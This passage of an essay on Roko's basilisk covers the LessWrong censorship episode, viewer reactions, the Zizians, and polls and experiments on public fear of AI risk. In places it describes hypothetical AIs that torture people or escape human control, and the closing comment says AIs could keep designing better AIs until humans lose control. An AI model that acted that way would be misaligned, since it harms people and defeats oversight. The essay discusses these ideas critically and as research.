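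This attention is a standard example of the Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something makes more people look for it. The name comes from the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued over a photograph of her house and made it famous. On LessWrong, moderators left pages full of "comment deleted" markers, so everyone could see that something had been hidden and roughly where. One user, angry about the censorship, threatened to email right-wing bloggers each time they saw a deleted post, hoping to provoke harmful regulation and so make a global catastrophe slightly more likely. Yudkowsky, who had recommended ignoring blackmail, didn't give in.

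After the deletion, outsiders also had to rely on LessWrong's critics for the text of the post. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a scholarly paper that treats such thought experiments as a kind of implicit religion, cites RationalWiki's copy and notes that LessWrong had deleted the original.

None of this proves that censorship always backfires, because nobody hears about the cases where it works. In 2015, one LessWrong user gave the example of Reddit's technology forum, saying that a bot had removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Unlike the bot, which gave no reasons, Yudkowsky gave his in capital letters under a post that people had already read.

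## What the videos do to public ideas about AI risk

Someone who watches a video about Roko's basilisk might only learn that the idea exists, might come to believe or fear it, or might decide that this is what AI researchers worry about. It helps to distinguish these effects, because many people know scary stories that they don't believe.

No published study seems to have measured any of these effects for basilisk videos, so the evidence is indirect. There is good evidence that some people discover the idea on YouTube, and little evidence that the videos frighten them. People do confuse the basilisk with ordinary concern about AI, but nobody has traced that confusion to a video.

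### How viewers react

A user on Lemmy, a network of forums similar to Reddit, posted a summary of the basilisk and said they had discovered the idea by chance through a Kyle Hill video. The basilisk reminded them a little of The Game, a long-running joke in which you lose whenever you remember that you are playing.

Most commenters were unimpressed. In the most popular reply, which had 131 upvotes about two years later, a commenter called the basilisk the type of information hazard that is "really dumb if you think about it". The next commenter called it silly because an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing anyone. Another invented "Feather's Mongoose", an AI that punishes people who tried to build the basilisk, which is a version of the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. A former Mormon compared the basilisk to their parents' belief that hell is only for people who learn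 the truth and then reject it.

These commenters are not a representative sample of Hill's audience. They chose to comment, and most gave no sign of having watched the video. Anyone who was frightened also had a good reason to keep quiet, because the top comment called the idea dumb. And since Hill's video is a rebuttal, its viewers may well be calmer than people who hear only the scary version.

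It's also hard to tell from the jokes whether people are worried. The anthropologist Beth Singler, who has studied online reactions to AI, found that people often express anxiety through memes, parody and science fiction references. When Boston Dynamics released a video of its Atlas robot leaping over obstacles in October 2018, some Twitter users joked about Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, and others wrote that each new video scared them a little more. The Lemmy user who wrote "All hail the basilisk" was almost certainly joking, but may still have felt uneasy.

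The name has also reached people close to government. Sriram Krishnan mentioned the basilisk in July 2026, a month after leaving his job as a senior White House adviser on AI. According to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, he had earlier been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and worked briefly at Twitter under Elon Musk. Someone with that career had many chances to hear about the basilisk without YouTube, so his remark suggests that the idea has spread, but not that the videos spread it.

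### Distress and the Zizians

Most of the documented distress involves people who read about the idea or discussed it, including Roko and the LessWrong readers who emailed RationalWiki for help. In a June 2018 Twitter exchange recorded by Singler, one person wrote that if every child born from now on would suffer at the hands of an AI "in a Roko's basilisk way", they would choose not to have any. This was a hypothetical, and the exchange doesn't show where the person had learned the idea. Nobody has publicly traced a case like these to a video, though a viewer who lost a few nights' sleep would probably leave no record.

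The Why Files makes a much more serious claim in its episode description on Audioboom, which advertises the story of "the cult it inspired" and of six deaths. The description doesn't name the cult, but it fits the Zizians, a small group around the blogger Ziz LaSota that news reports have linked to six deaths.

The New York Times reported in 2025 that LaSota was preoccupied with the basilisk, and quoted a blog post in which LaSota described coming to expect torture until the end of the universe. LaSota feared being punished for persisting in trying to save the world, by "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s". This fear may have grown out of the basilisk, but it nearly reverses Roko's argument, in which a benevolent AI punishes people for doing too little.

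The Why Files' claim that the idea "inspired" a cult needs evidence that it brought the members together or moved them to violence, and LaSota's blog post isn't evidence of either. Anna Salamon, the director of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills and has close ties to the LessWrong community, blamed a broader, all-or-nothing belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everyone. She told the Times she considered that belief already part of the way to a doomsday cult. It would be accurate to describe the Zizians as a group whose central figure feared a version of the basilisk.

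### What people say they fear from AI

There is very little evidence in surveys that videos have made large numbers of people afraid of a vengeful AI.

The largest recent poll comes from Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the AI model Claude. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 and gave them a list of 20 possible harms, so the poll could not measure fears that were not on the list. Job loss worried 64% of respondents, becoming unable to think without AI worried 56%, and misinformation worried 52%. Criminal use of AI, surveillance and terrorist use of AI each worried more respondents than AI "going rogue" did.

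In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a survey of 5,023 US adults in June 2025, 57% rated AI's risks to society as high. Pew asked this group to explain why in their own words. 27% gave the erosion of human abilities and connections as a main reason, and 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI. That 17% is about one in ten of all adults, and even they may not have had a rebellious machine in mind. The man Pew quotes as an example was worried that society would regulate AI too slowly.

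For another study, researchers searched for the fears that people express online, where the basilisk is best known. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes how they compiled 16 common concerns and put them to 403 Americans in October 2025. Misinformation ranked first. The list included superintelligence, weaponised drones and even the possibility that AIs themselves might suffer, but not an AI that punishes people for failing to build it. The researchers chose which concerns to include, so the omission is weak evidence, but it suggests that far more people know the basilisk as a story than worry about it.

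### How far a frightening message moves people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how messages about AI catastrophe change opinion. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions on one topic: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in topic.

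The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still rated as likelier than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and didn't reappear in the larger third experiment.

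A short message can make people somewhat more worried about AI catastrophe without making them forget other concerns. A basilisk video may do the same, but an experiment with five newspaper-style headlines is weak evidence about the effect of a half-hour video on a deadly cult. Researchers could test the videos with almost the same design. They could randomly assign people to watch a basilisk video, a serious explanation of AI risk or something unrelated, then ask them what AI researchers worry about, and ask again a month later.

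The experiments also measured only what individuals think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that they don't show whether stories of doom affect funding or regulators' attention. It also suggests that human-like descriptions may make imagined AIs feel more vivid, and calls for research to test this. Roko's basilisk, an AI that holds a grudge, would be a good test case.

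Some evidence suggests that newcomers' views are the easiest to change. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then presented counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

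| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject. People who knew a little about it also gained the most confidence in their answers after about an hour, 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

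The study was small and had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author. Still, it would not be surprising if people with few settled views changed them most, which is a reason to care about what they hear first. For some people, that is a list of scary theories. The comparison is limited, though, because Soares was trying to persuade his audience, while most basilisk videos seem meant to entertain.

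Persuading people at scale appears to be harder. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children did best. They suggest this is partly because people engage with dangers they can relate to their own lives, and a takeover by a superintelligence feels remote. The warning to the viewer in basilisk videos makes a remote danger personal, which may be why the basilisk makes better entertainment than the standard argument about AI risk.

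### How the basilisk differs from the usual concern

The standard concern about AI is that people will build a powerful AI that pursues the wrong goals or escapes their control. Such an AI could kill people because they were in its way, without resenting anybody, and people who had never heard of it would be in as much danger as everyone else. Someone who mistook the basilisk for this concern would get nearly all of it wrong. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, made a video in early 2026 to set out a full argument for concern about existential risk "via loss of control over AI".

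Roko's AI, by contrast, has the good goals its makers intended. The practical lessons also conflict. In the popular version of the basilisk, the safe choice is to help build the AI as soon as possible, whereas someone who fears losing control of AI has a reason to slow down, or at least to solve the safety problems first.

The mix-up is understandable, because the same people appear in both stories. Yudkowsky, the furious founder in the basilisk videos, also co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, and the 80,000 Hours video explains that book.

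Videos about the standard concern about AI now have very large audiences. In a post announcing a later video, 80,000 Hours wrote that "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence" had recently passed 10 million views. By April 2026, the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat, had 5.8 million views on YouTube, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It is unconfirmed whether any basilisk video has come close to either figure. A viewer who becomes curious about AI risk can easily find the real argument on YouTube.

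### Superstition or harmless fun

The case against the videos is that they make concern about AI look like superstition. Someone who first hears of AI risk through a story about a punishing god and a forum full of frightened programmers could reasonably conclude that the whole subject is a religion.

Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* analyses the basilisk as implicit religion, a commitment that takes a religious form in a setting people consider secular. It traces the idea's debt to older religious arguments and points out the tension in a community that contrasts its own rationality with religion. Some LessWrong users had noticed the likeness themselves and said they had first heard the idea in Sunday school. In other work, Singler argues that people become anxious when they perceive a mind where they don't expect one. The basilisk is an extreme example, since it seems to act on people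 now although it doesn't exist yet.

A warning about AI can sound like a prophecy and still be correct, so none of this settles whether AI is dangerous.

Critics use the basilisk to dismiss the wider concern. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), an essay by Albert Burneko, opens with it and then turns to two Anthropic engineers who had warned that AI could kill everyone within about a decade. Burneko calls such warnings laughable when applied to today's public AI. He argues that the basilisk and the industry alarmists' warnings rely on the same trick of presenting powerful AI as inevitable so that nobody asks whether to build it. This may be fair to some people at AI companies, but it doesn't fit Roko, who wanted nobody to build the AI he described, or Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

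Burneko's essay shows that the basilisk can damage the reputation of AI-risk research, but it isn't evidence that YouTube did the damage. Critics make the same charge without mentioning the basilisk. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public discusses risk, quotes a Washington Post article in which critics say that claims about AI and extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". Trippenbach and colleagues blame Hollywood for a similar problem, arguing that films such as *The Matrix* help people imagine losing control of AI but also make the idea seem like something for superhero villains. Basilisk videos probably add a little to an impression that many people would have anyway.

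The argument that the videos are harmless, or even useful, is that most people laugh at the idea and a few go on to learn something better. The Lemmy thread has examples of both harm and benefit. One user wrote that the original post and its comments made them glad they had never bothered with LessWrong. Another thanked a commenter for explaining acausal trade, the wider theory of dealing with agents one can't contact, and planned to look into it further. When someone asked why anybody would build an AI that tortures people, a commenter replied that people might not build it themselves, because AIs could keep designing better AIs until humans lost control of them, and that this was exactly what worried people about AI.
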